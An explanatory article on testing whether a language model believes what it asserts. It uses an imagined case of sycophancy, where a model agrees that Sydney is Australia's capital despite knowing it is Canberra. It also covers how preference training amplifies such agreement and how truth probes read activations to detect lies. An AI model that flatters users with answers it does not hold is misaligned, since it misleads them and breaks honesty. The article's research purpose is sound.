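# Testing whether a language model believes what it says

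## Saying and believing in a language model

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, produces text in response to text. Much of its output consists of assertions, or statements presented as true. Readers tend to assume that these assertions reflect what the model has worked out about the world. Researchers in machine learning and philosophy have devised tests of that assumption. Most of these tests use a deliberately minimal definition of belief as a state that carries information about the world and guides reasoning and action across many situations. Belief in this functional sense does not imply consciousness.

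In an imagined example used throughout, a user asks a model for the capital of Australia, and the model correctly answers Canberra. In a separate conversation, another user says the capital is Sydney and asks for confirmation, and the same model agrees. This is sycophancy, which means agreeing with a user's stated view despite answering correctly when no view is stated. The Canberra answer rules out plain ignorance. For the same reason, *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) restricts its analysis to questions where the model demonstrably knows the right answer under a neutral prompt. "Knows" has to mean "answers correctly" there, which leaves open the harder question of whether the correct answer expresses a belief.

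### How a model arrives at an answer

Given a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, a language model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The program picks a token with a fairly high probability, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer sequence. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) give the example "New Orleans is in", after which a good model makes "Louisiana" likely and "banana" very unlikely. After "The capital of Australia is", "Canberra" should be the most likely, with perhaps a little probability on "Sydney", since people sometimes make that mistake in writing.

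Between the input and these probabilities lies a stack of layers, 96 of them in OpenAI's GPT-3. The model keeps a long list of numbers, a vector, for each token position. Within a layer, an attention block brings information from earlier positions to the current one, and a feed-forward network then processes each position separately. Both blocks add their results to the vector and leave the rest of it in place. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, set out the formulas, which come down to this for each position:

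state after a layer = state before it + attention output + feed-forward output

This running sum is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel, because the layers exchange information only by reading from it and adding to it. What one layer adds stays there unless a later layer deletes it. After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by a matrix to get a score for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then converts these scores into probabilities.

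So what a model computes can differ from what it outputs. For example, an early layer could add information that favours Canberra, a later layer could add information that favours Sydney more strongly, and the final probabilities would reflect only the total.

Attention also runs in one direction. The state at a position can draw on earlier positions but never on later ones, as *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) explains for readers from psychology. If a user asks for the capital and then adds "I think it's Sydney", the remark doesn't change the vectors over the words of the question. It can only have an effect at the remark itself or after it.

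### How training turns a text predictor into an assistant

In pre-training, the first stage of training, developers show the model the opening of a passage, have it predict the next token, and adjust its parameters slightly to make the actual next token more probable. After a very large number of these steps, they have a base model, which has learned only to predict text and has not been trained on instructions or preferences. Given a dialogue in which someone claims that Sydney is the capital of Australia, a base model predicts what the other speaker would plausibly write, whether or not it is true.

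Some critics argue that a language model cannot believe anything because it is trained to predict sequences and does nothing else. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses what training rewards with how the system earns the reward. Evolution selected humans for reproductive success, yet humans track the truth in some domains because doing so helped them reproduce. The reply seems right, but it shows only that the training objective doesn't rule out belief. A model might or might not track truth as a means to prediction, and Herrmann and Levinstein accept both possibilities.

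Developers then turn the base model into an assistant. They start with instruction tuning, a form of supervised fine-tuning in which the model learns to imitate example responses to instructions. Next comes preference tuning, which trains the model on judgements of which of several responses is better. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI did this for InstructGPT, a set of models built on GPT-3. About 40 contractors wrote demonstrations of good responses, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on these, using roughly 13,000 prompts. Contractors then ranked between four and nine responses to the same prompt, and a separate network, the reward model, learned to predict which response people would prefer. Finally, the researchers used reinforcement learning to adjust the language model towards responses that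 the reward model scored highly, with a penalty for drifting far from the fine-tuned model. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO, a method that pursues the same objective without a separate reward model or a reinforcement learning loop. DPO trains the model directly on pairs of responses. It raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, measured against a frozen reference copy of the model, and makes larger updates for pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order.

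Neither method's training objective includes a term for truth, so both favour a false response that people prefer over a true one they like less. Training on preferences can still favour true answers. Rafailov and colleagues motivate it with the case of a misconception that half of all people hold, which developers want the model to be aware of but not to assert in half of its answers. But if raters prefer responses that agree with users, the training favours agreement even when users are wrong. Ouyang and colleagues report that when their criteria conflicted, they prioritised helpfulness to the user during training and had labellers prioritise truthfulness and harmlessness only in the final evaluations.

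Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out how a taste for agreement among raters reaches the model. Both RLHF and DPO commonly assume the Bradley-Terry model, on which the difference in reward between two responses equals the logarithm of the odds that people prefer one to the other. Suppose raters choose a reply that agrees about Sydney over a reply that corrects the user 60% of the time, which is odds of 1.5. Suppose also, to keep the arithmetic simple, that all agreeing replies earn one reward and all correcting replies another. Then the fully optimised model satisfies

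tuned odds of agreeing = starting odds of agreeing × 1.5^(1/β)

where β is the strength of the penalty for drifting. With β at 0.4, a model that started out agreeing 20% of the time ends at about 41%, and one that started at 1% ends below 3%. (These figures are invented for illustration.) Shapira and colleagues accordingly conclude that the amplification all but vanishes where the starting model is confident whatever the user thinks. That would make a well-known fact like Canberra fairly safe, though not under every setting. With β at 0.1, the model that began at 1% ends near 37%.

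The equation describes only the probabilities of responses. The same shift towards Sydney could come from a change in how the model represents Australia, or from a change in how the model gets from an unchanged representation to its answer. Laubrock asks whether post-training (everything after pre-training) changes what a model represents or how the model reads that representation out. According to the influential superficial alignment hypothesis, post-training mainly teaches format and style and adds little knowledge. If so, reports should change more easily than beliefs.

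Finding out what a training stage did requires comparing the same model before and after that stage. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. The institute released checkpoints, or saved copies, from every stage, which makes such comparisons possible. The family's assistants go through supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which rewards answers that can be checked in domains such as mathematics. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) lists public checkpoints for several other families, including Olmo 2, Tülu 3 and Zephyr.

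Comparing a base model with the finished assistant mixes the effects of all the training stages between them. To isolate preference tuning, a researcher can compare the supervised checkpoint with the DPO checkpoint. Base training isn't always sharply separate from the later stages, since Ettinger and colleagues deliberately mixed instruction data and written-out reasoning into a later phase of Olmo 3's base training.

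### Four explanations of the Sydney answer

The tuned model may agree that Australia's capital is Sydney because of a *changed belief*, meaning that preference training replaced Canberra with Sydney in the internal state that represents the capital. Another possibility is a *changed report*, meaning that this state still represents Canberra and training changed only the model's answers to users who think otherwise.

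Alternatively, the model may have taken the user's remark as evidence and treated Sydney as the capital from then on, as a person might revise an opinion after hearing a confident claim from someone who ought to know. This would be a *belief for the conversation*, because the model starts each new conversation in its original state, with no memory of earlier prompts.

The model may also have *no stable belief*. It would then have learned many patterns of wording, some ending in Canberra and some in Sydney, and the prompt would determine which one the model follows. *Exploring the System 1 Thinking Capability of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) includes an example that seems to fit this description. Asked which city the Sydney Opera House is in, a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, wrote out a line of thought that called Sydney "the capital", though no user had suggested it,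 and settled on Petersham as the location. The phrase is ambiguous, because Sydney is the capital of New South Wales, and one example establishes little. But it shows that a model can waver even when it isn't trying to agree with a user.

These explanations make different predictions, and four kinds of observation can help distinguish between them. A tester can continue the conversation with a question that depends on the capital without naming it, such as whether Australia's seat of government is on the coast (Sydney is coastal, while Canberra is inland). The tester can also have the model make a choice, for example which flight to book for a user who wants to visit the national parliament. The tester can ask the question neutrally in a new conversation, or examine the activations, the numbers in the residual stream, while the model answers.

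| Explanation | Later reasoning | Choices | Neutral question, new conversation | Internal activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed belief | Proceeds from Sydney, with or without the remark | Flight to Sydney | Sydney | Favour Sydney after tuning, Canberra before it |
| Changed report | Proceeds from Canberra once the capital is no longer the topic | Flight to Canberra | Canberra | Favour Canberra even while the model answers Sydney |
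| Belief for the conversation | Proceeds from Sydney until the conversation ends | Flight to Sydney in this conversation, to Canberra in others | Canberra | Favour Sydney after the remark, Canberra without it |
| No stable belief | Varies with the wording | Vary with the set-up | Varies with the wording | Favour neither city consistently across wordings |

The model answered Canberra when nobody had mentioned Sydney, which is evidence against a changed belief. Its belief could still have changed if "Canberra" were a stock phrase that the model's reasoning ignores, but that is unlikely. A changed belief is a much more plausible explanation when a tuned model gets a fact wrong without anyone suggesting the wrong answer and its base version got the fact right.

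A changed report and a belief for the conversation are harder to tell apart. In both cases, the model should answer Canberra in a new conversation, so the evidence has to come from the conversation in which the user spoke. Even there, the model's reasoning can mislead. A model that still represents Canberra as the answer but keeps agreeing with the user might reason aloud from Sydney to stay consistent with what it has already written. Activations avoid this problem, but they are hard to interpret. Researchers usually read them with a truth probe, a simple classifier that predicts from a model's activations whether a statement is true, and an accurate probe does not show that the model uses the information the probe picks up. A single pair of prompts cannot establish that a model has no stable belief, so researchers need to ask the same question in many wordings.

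The explanations can also combine. Preference training might teach a model to give users' remarks more weight as evidence, in which case training leads the model to form a belief that lasts for the conversation. Comparing a matched pair of checkpoints can help identify the cause of the agreement, even if it doesn't show whether the model believes what it says. If the supervised checkpoint agrees about Sydney as readily as the preference-tuned one, preference tuning probably didn't cause the agreement.

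### Why the model's own word cannot settle it

Asking the model "Do you really believe that?" doesn't show whether it does, because the reply is another assertion, produced by the same trained parameters as the Sydney answer. A model that answers "Sydney" to please the user is likely to say yes for the same reason, so a yes doesn't distinguish it from a model that believes the answer.

Asking a model whether it really believes something also signals doubt, much like the challenge "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", which Shapira and colleagues describe as a standard way of putting pressure on a model. If the model now switches to Canberra, it may have dropped a pretence, or it may be agreeing with the user a second time.

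With people, economists and decision theorists get around this by rewarding honesty with money, through either a bet or a scoring rule. Herrmann and Levinstein use the Brier score as their example of a scoring rule. A person announces a probability x for a claim and receives 1 − (1 − x)² dollars if the claim is true and 1 − x² dollars if it is false. If their actual confidence is p, the expected payment is highest at x = p, so anyone who wants the money does best to announce their actual confidence. But a language model cannot receive the payment, and it is unclear that it would care about money if it could. Without that incentive, the probability it announces is still only an assertion.

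Ouyang and colleagues ran into the same difficulty when developing InstructGPT. They wrote that measuring honesty would require comparing what the model says with what it believes the right answer to be, and they saw no way to infer the beliefs of a "big black box". They instead measured truthfulness, meaning whether the model's statements about the world are true. A truthfulness test would mark the Sydney answer wrong but would not distinguish among the four explanations.

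Herrmann and Levinstein propose looking inside the model, where researchers with access to its parameters can inspect and alter every state. They prioritised this partly because they thought there was little behavioural evidence to use. In 2024, they wrote that models simply output probabilities over tokens and have no robust way of acting on the world. That is less true of more recent assistants. Ettinger and colleagues, for example, trained Olmo 3 Instruct to call functions in other software, and a model that can place a booking leaves a record of choices that researchers can compare with its statements.

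## Philosophical accounts of belief and the test each one implies

An assistant might tell a user that Sydney is Australia's capital and then, when the user wants to visit the national parliament, book a flight to Canberra. Whether the booking reveals what the model believes depends on what a belief is, and philosophers disagree about that. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006), they share the starting point that believing something means taking it to be true, whether or not one is thinking about it at the time. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives the example of someone who believes that Paris is the capital of France even while asleep. A neural network would hold such standing beliefs in its weights, the parameters that training adjusts. A model could therefore have the belief that Canberra is the capital stored in its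 weights without using it in a particular reply.

### Belief as a stored representation

Representationalists hold that someone believes a claim if they have an internal representation of it that plays the right role. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a robot that stores a sentence meaning that water is H2O. The robot behaves like a believer because it retrieves the sentence when someone asks what water is made of and combines it with other sentences to work out a reply.

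Whether a state is a belief depends as much on its role as on its content. Some marine bacteria contain tiny magnets that line up with the Earth's field and lead them down, away from oxygen-rich water that is toxic to them. The philosopher Fred Dretske thought that the magnets represent a direction but the bacteria have no beliefs. He thought beliefs require an integrated set of representational systems, acquired partly by learning and ready to guide behaviour, which the bacteria lack.

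So a representationalist who suspects that the model believes Canberra while saying Sydney needs to show that an internal state carries the information that Canberra is the capital, and that the model relies on this state elsewhere, for instance when it works out whether the seat of government is on the coast. If removing the state left the model's inferences and bookings unchanged, the state would look more like an unused record than a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein include this requirement, which they call "use", among their four conditions for a belief-like state.

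Failing to find a separate Canberra state would prove less. People believe that there are fewer than 9 planets, fewer than 10 and fewer than 11, but nobody supposes that they store each of these claims. Representationalists usually call a belief implicit if the believer can quickly derive it from something stored. But a chess program might nearly always bring its queen out early although nothing in it represents that aim. Anyone who counts every such pattern as a belief, whatever the program stores, has more or less given up representationalism.

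In some systems the stored state is easy to read. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) discusses language agents, which combine a language model with a written memory, and proposes that the declarative sentences in that memory are the best candidates for the agent's beliefs. A tester could search the memory for "The capital of Australia is Sydney", but would still have to check that the agent used the sentence in planning. For ordinary models, Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue that methods for matching internal features to beliefs are too fragile unless researchers ground them in behaviour. That seems right, and a representationalist can accept much of it, since researchers usually find out what a state does by studying behaviour.

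### Belief as a pattern of dispositions

*A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* (Schwitzgebel, 2000) treats believing as nothing more than being disposed to do and experience certain things. Someone who believes there is beer in the fridge will tend to say so, go to the fridge when they want one, conclude that there is beer in the house, and feel surprised if the fridge is empty. Schwitzgebel calls this cluster a dispositional stereotype. The more of it a person matches, and the more central the matching parts, the more appropriate it is to say they have the belief. No single disposition is necessary or sufficient, so the Sydney answer alone can't settle whether the model has the belief.

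Schwitzgebel also excuses some departures from the stereotype. Joe, who is stingy with his beer, might tell a thirsty guest that he has none. He still counts as believing the beer is there, because his denial is confined to a narrow set of circumstances and he will fit the stereotype again once the guest leaves. Yielding to outside pressure can be excused in the same way. Schwitzgebel doubts that any strict rule separates excused departures from real ones, but the idea of confinement suggests that testers in the Sydney case could vary the circumstances and see how far the departure spreads. If the model departs from the Canberra pattern only when it replies to users who say otherwise, it resembles Joe. If it also books flights to Sydney for people who never mentioned the capital, the departure has no obvious excuse.

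Some patterns fit neither description. In another of Schwitzgebel's examples, Geraldine sincerely denies to a friend that her son smokes marijuana, but she is suspicious when he comes home at 2 a.m. with bloodshot eyes. Schwitzgebel argues that once we have described all her dispositions, there is no further fact about what she really believes. A model may be a similar case if it answers "Canberra" to a neutral question but talks and plans as if the capital were Sydney for the rest of another conversation. In such a case, a representationalist would look inside the model for a stored answer, whereas a dispositionalist would not expect one to overturn a complete description of the model's dispositions.

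*Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes* (Moore and Botterill, 2023) argues that Schwitzgebel's changes to the older dispositional theory don't succeed, and disputes his claim that his version handles in-between cases better than representationalism. Language models raise a separate difficulty because his list includes several dispositions to feel something. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (Ward, Yang and colleagues, 2024) reports that Schwitzgebel has since proposed a modified notion, "belief*", that keeps the behavioural and cognitive dispositions and makes no claim about experience.

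Ward and colleagues tested part of this idea on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral. They asked whether a model that said yes to "Birds have wings" and "A blackbird is a bird" also said yes to "Blackbirds have wings". The base model Mistral-7B and its instruction-tuned version scored about the same for accuracy and coherence. The researchers measured only answers to direct questions, which sycophancy makes doubtful as evidence of belief. A model could pass the test and still take back its answer about blackbirds as soon as a user objected.

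### Belief as the best interpretation of behaviour

Interpretationists also start from behaviour, but they ask which beliefs and desires would make sense of it. Donald Davidson imagined having to work out what a speaker of a wholly unfamiliar language means, believes and wants from what the speaker does in its surroundings. David Lewis wrote in the same tradition. Daniel Dennett's version concerns prediction. When Heddy boards up her windows and stocks up on provisions, attributing to her the belief that a hurricane may be coming reveals a pattern that we couldn't see in a purely physical description. Dennett held that having beliefs consists in displaying patterns like this, so he accepted that a sophisticated enough chess machine might have beliefs.

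In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) apply the view to language models. In their formulation, a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if these attitudes, together with the assumption that the system is rational, explain its behaviour well. They stress that this does not require consciousness or even intelligence.

In the Sydney case, the model may have changed its report to please the user, or it may have taken the user's remark as evidence and formed a belief that lasts for the conversation. A tester can separate these explanations by varying how credible the user is and how much the user seems to want agreement. A model that aims to please should agree more often with a child who is guessing but badly wants to be right than with a government official who says Sydney in passing and invites correction. A model that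 weighs evidence should do the opposite. A later section describes a statistical test built on interpretationism.

Dennett and Davidson both accept that two incompatible interpretations may fit the same behaviour equally well, and that there may then be no fact about which is correct. This is a serious possibility for a model that only chats. As *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out, such a model has no clear distinction between acting and communicating. If it asserts one thing and later the opposite, it is not obvious which assertion reflects its belief. Observers can assume that animals have drives to feed and flee, but people disagree about which drives, if any, a language model has. An interpreter who doesn't know what a system wants can often fit its behaviour to several different beliefs.

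### Belief as a guide to action

Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher and mathematician, helped found the tradition in decision theory of inferring both beliefs and desires from a person's preferences. In this tradition, belief comes in degrees, and what someone will risk shows how strong their belief is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who thinks a restaurant is three times as likely to be open as closed. They should pay up to $0.75 for a ticket that pays $1 if it is open, so their degree of belief is 0.75.

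Language models can't collect winnings, but an assistant that books travel makes choices with costs for the user. Suppose that landing in the wrong city costs the user L dollars and that the Canberra ticket costs d dollars more than the Sydney one. If p is the model's degree of belief that parliament is in Canberra, the expected costs are

Canberra ticket: d + (1 − p) × L

Sydney ticket: p × L

To keep costs down, an assistant should therefore choose Canberra as long as the price difference d is less than L × (2p − 1), where p is its degree of belief. In an invented example where L is $400, a model that switches to Sydney once the difference passes $200 has a degree of belief of 0.75, and one that switches only at $392 has a degree of belief of 0.99. If the user's remark lowers the switching point, it has affected the model's choices as well as its wording.

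The calculation assumes that the model cares only about the user's costs. A model that also wanted to stay consistent with its earlier agreement would switch sooner, and the tester would mistake this desire for a weaker belief. Ramsey's approach addresses this problem by inferring beliefs and desires together from many choices, which requires the choices to be reasonably coherent.

### Acceptance, pretence and guessing

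A model may reason and act from a claim without believing it. Philosophers including L. Jonathan Cohen distinguish belief from acceptance, which is more voluntary and more closely tied to a particular practical purpose. A scientist may accept a theory as a basis for research without thinking it literally true. Michael Bratman gives a harder case, in which someone believes a claim but won't rely on it. Someone about to climb a ladder may already believe that it is stable but still check it first, because a fall could injure them badly. Similarly, an assistant might firmly believe that Australia's parliament is in Canberra and still look up the location before paying for a flight, even though the check looks like doubt.

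Pretence differs from belief in what counts as a mistake. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, give the example of imagining that one is the head chef at a French restaurant. There is nothing wrong with imagining this if it is false, but believing it would be an error. Pretence is easy to identify when a user asks for a story set in an Australia governed from Sydney. It is much harder when nobody has announced a story and the model treats the user's remark as the premise of one. The model might then draw every correct conclusion from Sydney, including that the seat of government is on the coast, and drop the premise when the conversation turned to something else. (If it is playing a character, there is also the question of whether the belief belongs to the character or the model.)

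Guessing is a problem because the sampling step can hide it. If a model gives Canberra a probability of 0.6 and Sydney 0.4, the program still picks one, and the resulting sentence may look as confident as any other. Hofweber and colleagues propose measuring the strength of a belief by asking "Is it the case that p?" and comparing the total probability of replies that assent with that of replies that dissent:

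strength of belief = assent ÷ (assent + dissent)

For instance, if replies such as "yes" have a total probability of 0.45, replies such as "no" have 0.05, and the rest goes to evasions, the result is 0.9. According to the paper, this measures only revealed belief and would fail for a model able to lie. Even a high result wouldn't rule out guessing. Someone with one ticket in a large, fair lottery may be 99.99% confident of losing and still regard the outcome as open. The same person may believe that their son is at school, despite being less confident of it.

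### Whether a text predictor can believe anything

Sceptics think that all these tests are misguided because a language model isn't the kind of system that could have beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein quote the computer scientist Murray Shanahan, who argues that a bare-bones language model doesn't really know anything because all it fundamentally does is "sequence prediction". Spelled out, the argument needs something like the following steps:

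1. Developers train a language model only to predict the next token.
2. A system does only what its training rewards.
3. Predicting text does not involve taking any of it to be true.
4. Therefore, a language model takes nothing to be true and has no beliefs.

The first premise describes base models but not assistants, which developers also train on preferences. Herrmann and Levinstein reject the second with their comparison to human evolution. Without the second premise, the third is little help to the sceptic. It may be possible to predict text without representing what is true, but whether a given model does so is an empirical question. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) go further in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, using studies of models' internal workings to argue that language models meet key conditions of several leading theories of representation.

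Hofweber and colleagues raise a different objection, which applies even if a model has an accurate internal picture of the world. They grant that a model's states may represent the world, and not just carry information as a dictionary does. But they argue that a representation is a belief only if truth is its standard of correctness, meaning that it is defective if false. In pre-training, a model's states are supposed to help it match the training text. If a false but simpler picture of the world did this better, it would not be defective by that standard. On this argument, a base model could represent Canberra as Australia's capital and still not believe it.

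They reply that later training can give the states a new function. If human raters reward truthful responses, training selects internal states partly for their contribution to truthfulness, so truth becomes part of their function. Connecting a model to the world through a camera, or training it on text that developers chose because it was true, might have the same effect. Text that merely happened to be true would not be enough. They admit that human feedback may connect a model only to what raters think is true.

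The admission matters for sycophancy because, if raters reward agreement, a state that produces "Sydney" is partly doing what training selected it to do. Preference tuning could then turn some of a model's representations into beliefs while giving others a standard of success that has little to do with truth.

The objection is also open to doubt. Human representations evolved because they helped people survive and reproduce, and a useful falsehood would sometimes have helped more than the truth. If human beliefs can still have truth as their standard, it is unclear why usefulness for prediction should prevent a model's beliefs from having the same standard. The objection also makes belief depend on a model's history. Two models with identical weights could differ in whether they have beliefs because their developers had different purposes, and no experiment on the finished models would detect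 the difference.

Hofweber and colleagues argue that what a failed consistency test shows depends on how the model was trained. They think a model tuned for truthfulness ought to be coherent, but that this norm doesn't apply to a base model, because it learns from text that contradicts itself. If a model gives both Canberra and Sydney as the capital of Australia, they count that as a failure of rationality only in the tuned model.

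### Whether a language model can assert anything

The tests require only that a model present a statement as true. Many philosophers think an assertion also has to meet a norm. *Assertion and Belief* (Zheng, Cao and colleagues, 2026) compares two candidate norms. The belief norm is that people should assert only what they believe, and the justification norm is that they should assert only what they have proper justification for.

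A statement can satisfy one of these norms and break the other. A woman on a glass skywalk has seen the inspection results and crossed safely many times, but she still expects the glass to give way. The justification norm allows her to say that the skywalk is safe, but the belief norm does not. A model that gives the Sydney reply while still believing the answer is Canberra breaks the belief norm. If it came to believe the answer was Sydney on a stranger's word, it satisfies the belief norm but arguably breaks the justification norm.

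Some philosophers deny that models can assert anything. Reto Gubelmann (2024) argues that language models cannot currently perform speech acts, which include promises and questions as well as assertions. Iwan Williams and Tim Bayne (2026) treat chatbots as a borderline case of assertion. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) go further in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, arguing that words have literal meaning only if certain intentions lie behind them, and that language models cannot plausibly have those intentions.

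Whether models have intentions depends on the same theories as whether they have beliefs. Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing?*, observes that if humans produced the replies that models do, we would assume they wanted to be cooperative and believed their replies were. Interpretationists can extend this assumption to models wherever it explains their behaviour well, and would then have reason to reject Hattiangadi and Schoubye's second premise. Even if that premise is true, most of the tests are still usable. If "Sydney" is a meaningless string that readers mistake for a claim, researchers can still check whether the model's bookings and later reasoning fit that claim.

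### Moore's paradox as a test

Zheng and colleagues used a puzzle from the philosopher G. E. Moore to test whether language models recognise the link between assertion and belief. Moore noticed that it is absurd to say "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is", even though both halves could be true. The usual explanation is that speakers who assert the first half present themselves as believing it, then deny that belief in the second. The absurdity should therefore disappear when the speaker is not asserting anything.

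The researchers took 200 simple claims, such as "The side gate is closed", and attributed three sentences about each to a speaker called Robin. One was a Moorean sentence ("The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that"), one was an ordinary sentence ending "but that's okay", and one was a contradiction ending "but it isn't". Twelve models judged whether what Robin said made sense, with and without written-out reasoning. Eleven were open-weight models from the Qwen3.5, K2-Horizon and Gemma 4 families, and the other was Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5. There was no matched pair, so the results can't show which stage of training produced the behaviour.

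All the models except Haiku with reasoning on ranked the sentences as people do, with the Moorean sentence between the ordinary one and the contradiction. Rewording the Moorean sentence generally did not make it more acceptable. The researchers then imagined a teacher asking Robin to read "The side gate is closed" from a worksheet and add a comment of her own. The table gives the percentage-point change in how often models accepted each sentence in this setting.

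| What Robin says | With reasoning | Without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| The worksheet sentence, "but I don't believe that" | +53 | +40 |
| The worksheet sentence, "but that's okay" | +6 | +15 |
| "It's my turn, but I don't believe that" | −4 | +10 |

The classroom setting alone doesn't explain the large increase, because the increase was small for "It's my turn", which was not on the worksheet. Most of the models seem to have responded to the difference between reading a sentence and asserting it.

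A model could get this right by working out what Robin must believe in order to say each sentence, or by remembering what people have written about Moore's paradox. To find out which, the researchers described 12 situations that differed in the facts, Robin's evidence, her belief and what she was doing. In one task, each model rated how likely Robin was to say various sentences in each situation. In another, it saw only the sentence and rated how likely each situation was. A listener who reasons about the speaker should connect the two ratings like this:

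probability of a situation, given the sentence ∝ prior probability of the situation × probability that Robin would say the sentence in it

If a model predicts that Robin would never say the sentence in some situation, it should rule that situation out when given the sentence, however common the situation is. With reasoning on, the models failed to rule out 27% to 58% of such situations, depending on the model family. Without reasoning, they failed to rule out 2% to 34%. In cases like the skywalk, most of the Qwen, Gemma and Haiku models predicted that Robin would follow her belief and say that the skywalk was *not* safe. But when given the Moorean sentence, they still treated the same situation as a likely explanation for it.

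The written reasoning supports the same conclusion. Zheng and colleagues collected 1,741 reasoning traces and used another language model to classify the steps. When the sentence appeared without context, 70% of the traces cited a rule, such as that sincere assertion implies belief, and immediately rejected the sentence. Haiku cited the rule in every skywalk trace and rejected the sentence on that basis about half the time, although the context made it acceptable. The classification found no trace in which a model reasoned from Robin's evidence and belief to what she could assert. The researchers caution that a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer, but the mismatch between the two sets of ratings doesn't depend on the traces.

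The models were judging Robin's sentences, so their answers don't show whether the models' own assertions express beliefs. The answers do weaken one possible sign of sincerity, which is that a model avoids sentences like "The capital is Sydney, but I don't believe that." A model that has learned the rule would avoid such sentences regardless of what it represents about Australia.

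## Four conditions on an internal state that counts as a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein say that for an internal state to count as a belief, it should be accurate and coherent, it should work the same way across subjects, and the model should use it. A state can meet each condition to a greater or lesser degree, and the more fully it meets them, the more helpful they think it is to call it a belief. They developed the conditions partly in response to the failures of truth probes, which also supply most of the evidence.

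### How researchers build a truth probe

A researcher starts with a list of statements that are indisputably true or false, with about half of them false. The researcher runs the language model on each statement and saves the residual stream vector at one layer and one token position, normally at or near the end so that the vector can reflect the whole statement. The researcher then trains a probe, a program much smaller than the language model, to predict from the saved vectors alone which statements are true.

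One very simple probe takes the average vector for the true statements, μ⁺, and subtracts the average vector for the false ones, μ⁻:

θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻

The result is a candidate truth direction, a direction in activation space along which true and false statements separate. To classify a new statement, the probe subtracts the overall average from the statement's vector, multiplies each number by the corresponding number in θ, and adds up the products. A positive total counts as "true". According to *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), this difference in means was first used to steer models, and Marks and Tegmark (2023) turned it into a classifier in *The Geometry of Truth*.

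Suppose a model's vectors contained two numbers instead of thousands. The model produces (1, 2) for "The capital of Australia is Canberra" and (1, 4) for "The capital of France is Paris". For the false claims that the capitals are Sydney and Rome, it produces (−1, −2) and (−1, −4). The averages for the true and false statements are (1, 3) and (−1, −3), so θ, their difference, is (2, 6). The Canberra statement scores 2 × 1 + 6 × 2 = 14 and the Sydney statement scores −14, so the probe classifies both correctly.

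Many probes instead use logistic regression, which looks for the boundary that best separates the two groups. Marks and Tegmark point out that if the model also represents another feature along a direction that isn't perpendicular to the truth direction, logistic regression tilts its own direction to reduce the interference. The probe can then classify well without pointing along the truth direction. In their tests on Meta's LLaMA-2 base models, logistic regression classified better than the other method in the smallest model, with 7 billion parameters, and about as well in the larger ones.

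### Accuracy

Accuracy requires the state to be right about most of what we would expect the model to know. Herrmann and Levinstein include this condition because true beliefs should help explain why language models perform so well. If a model performed well even though most of its supposed beliefs were false, something other than belief would explain its performance.

They considered requiring only that beliefs be reasonable given the training text, because a developer could train a model on misleading text and its false beliefs would then be reasonable. They required accuracy instead because it is much easier to check. Testers can therefore use only questions with settled answers, which excludes claims like "humans have free will." The requirement still allows some false beliefs, since a state that is right about most capitals could be wrong about Australia's.

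Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell relied on accuracy alone in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (2023). They trained probes on activations from OPT-6.7b, a base model from Meta, using 6,084 statements about six subjects, such as animals, cities and chemical elements. They trained on five subjects and tested on the sixth to check whether the probes had learned something general, and the probes did fairly well.

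In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) rebuilt these probes for LLaMA 30b, another base model from Meta. On scientific facts, the probes were right 81% to 83% of the time, depending on the layer. When the researchers negated the statements, turning "The earth orbits the sun" into "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy fell to between 37% and 41%, below the roughly 50% expected from guessing. New probes, trained on the original facts and on 550 negated statements about companies, reached only 53% to 60%.

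A score of 37% is worse than guessing, which suggests that the probes had picked up a real pattern that points to the wrong answer in negated sentences. This could happen in the invented model if the first number in its vectors tracks truth and the second tracks how closely the words in the sentence go together. "Canberra" goes with "Australia" whether or not the sentence contains "not".

| Statement about Australia's capital | Truth value | Vector | Score with θ = (2, 6) | Score with θ = (2, 0) |
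|---|---|---|---|---|
| It is Canberra | True | (1, 2) | 14 | 2 |
| It is Sydney | False | (−1, −2) | −14 | −2 |
| It is not Canberra | False | (−1, 2) | 10 | −2 |
| It is not Sydney | True | (1, −2) | −10 | 2 |

The probe with θ = (2, 6) relies mostly on the second number, so it misclassifies both negated statements. If the researcher adds the negated versions of all four training statements, the second number averages to zero in both groups, the direction becomes (2, 0), and the probe classifies every statement correctly. Marks and Tegmark found something similar in real models. When they added negated statements about cities to the training data, their probes improved on negated statements about the meanings of Spanish words.

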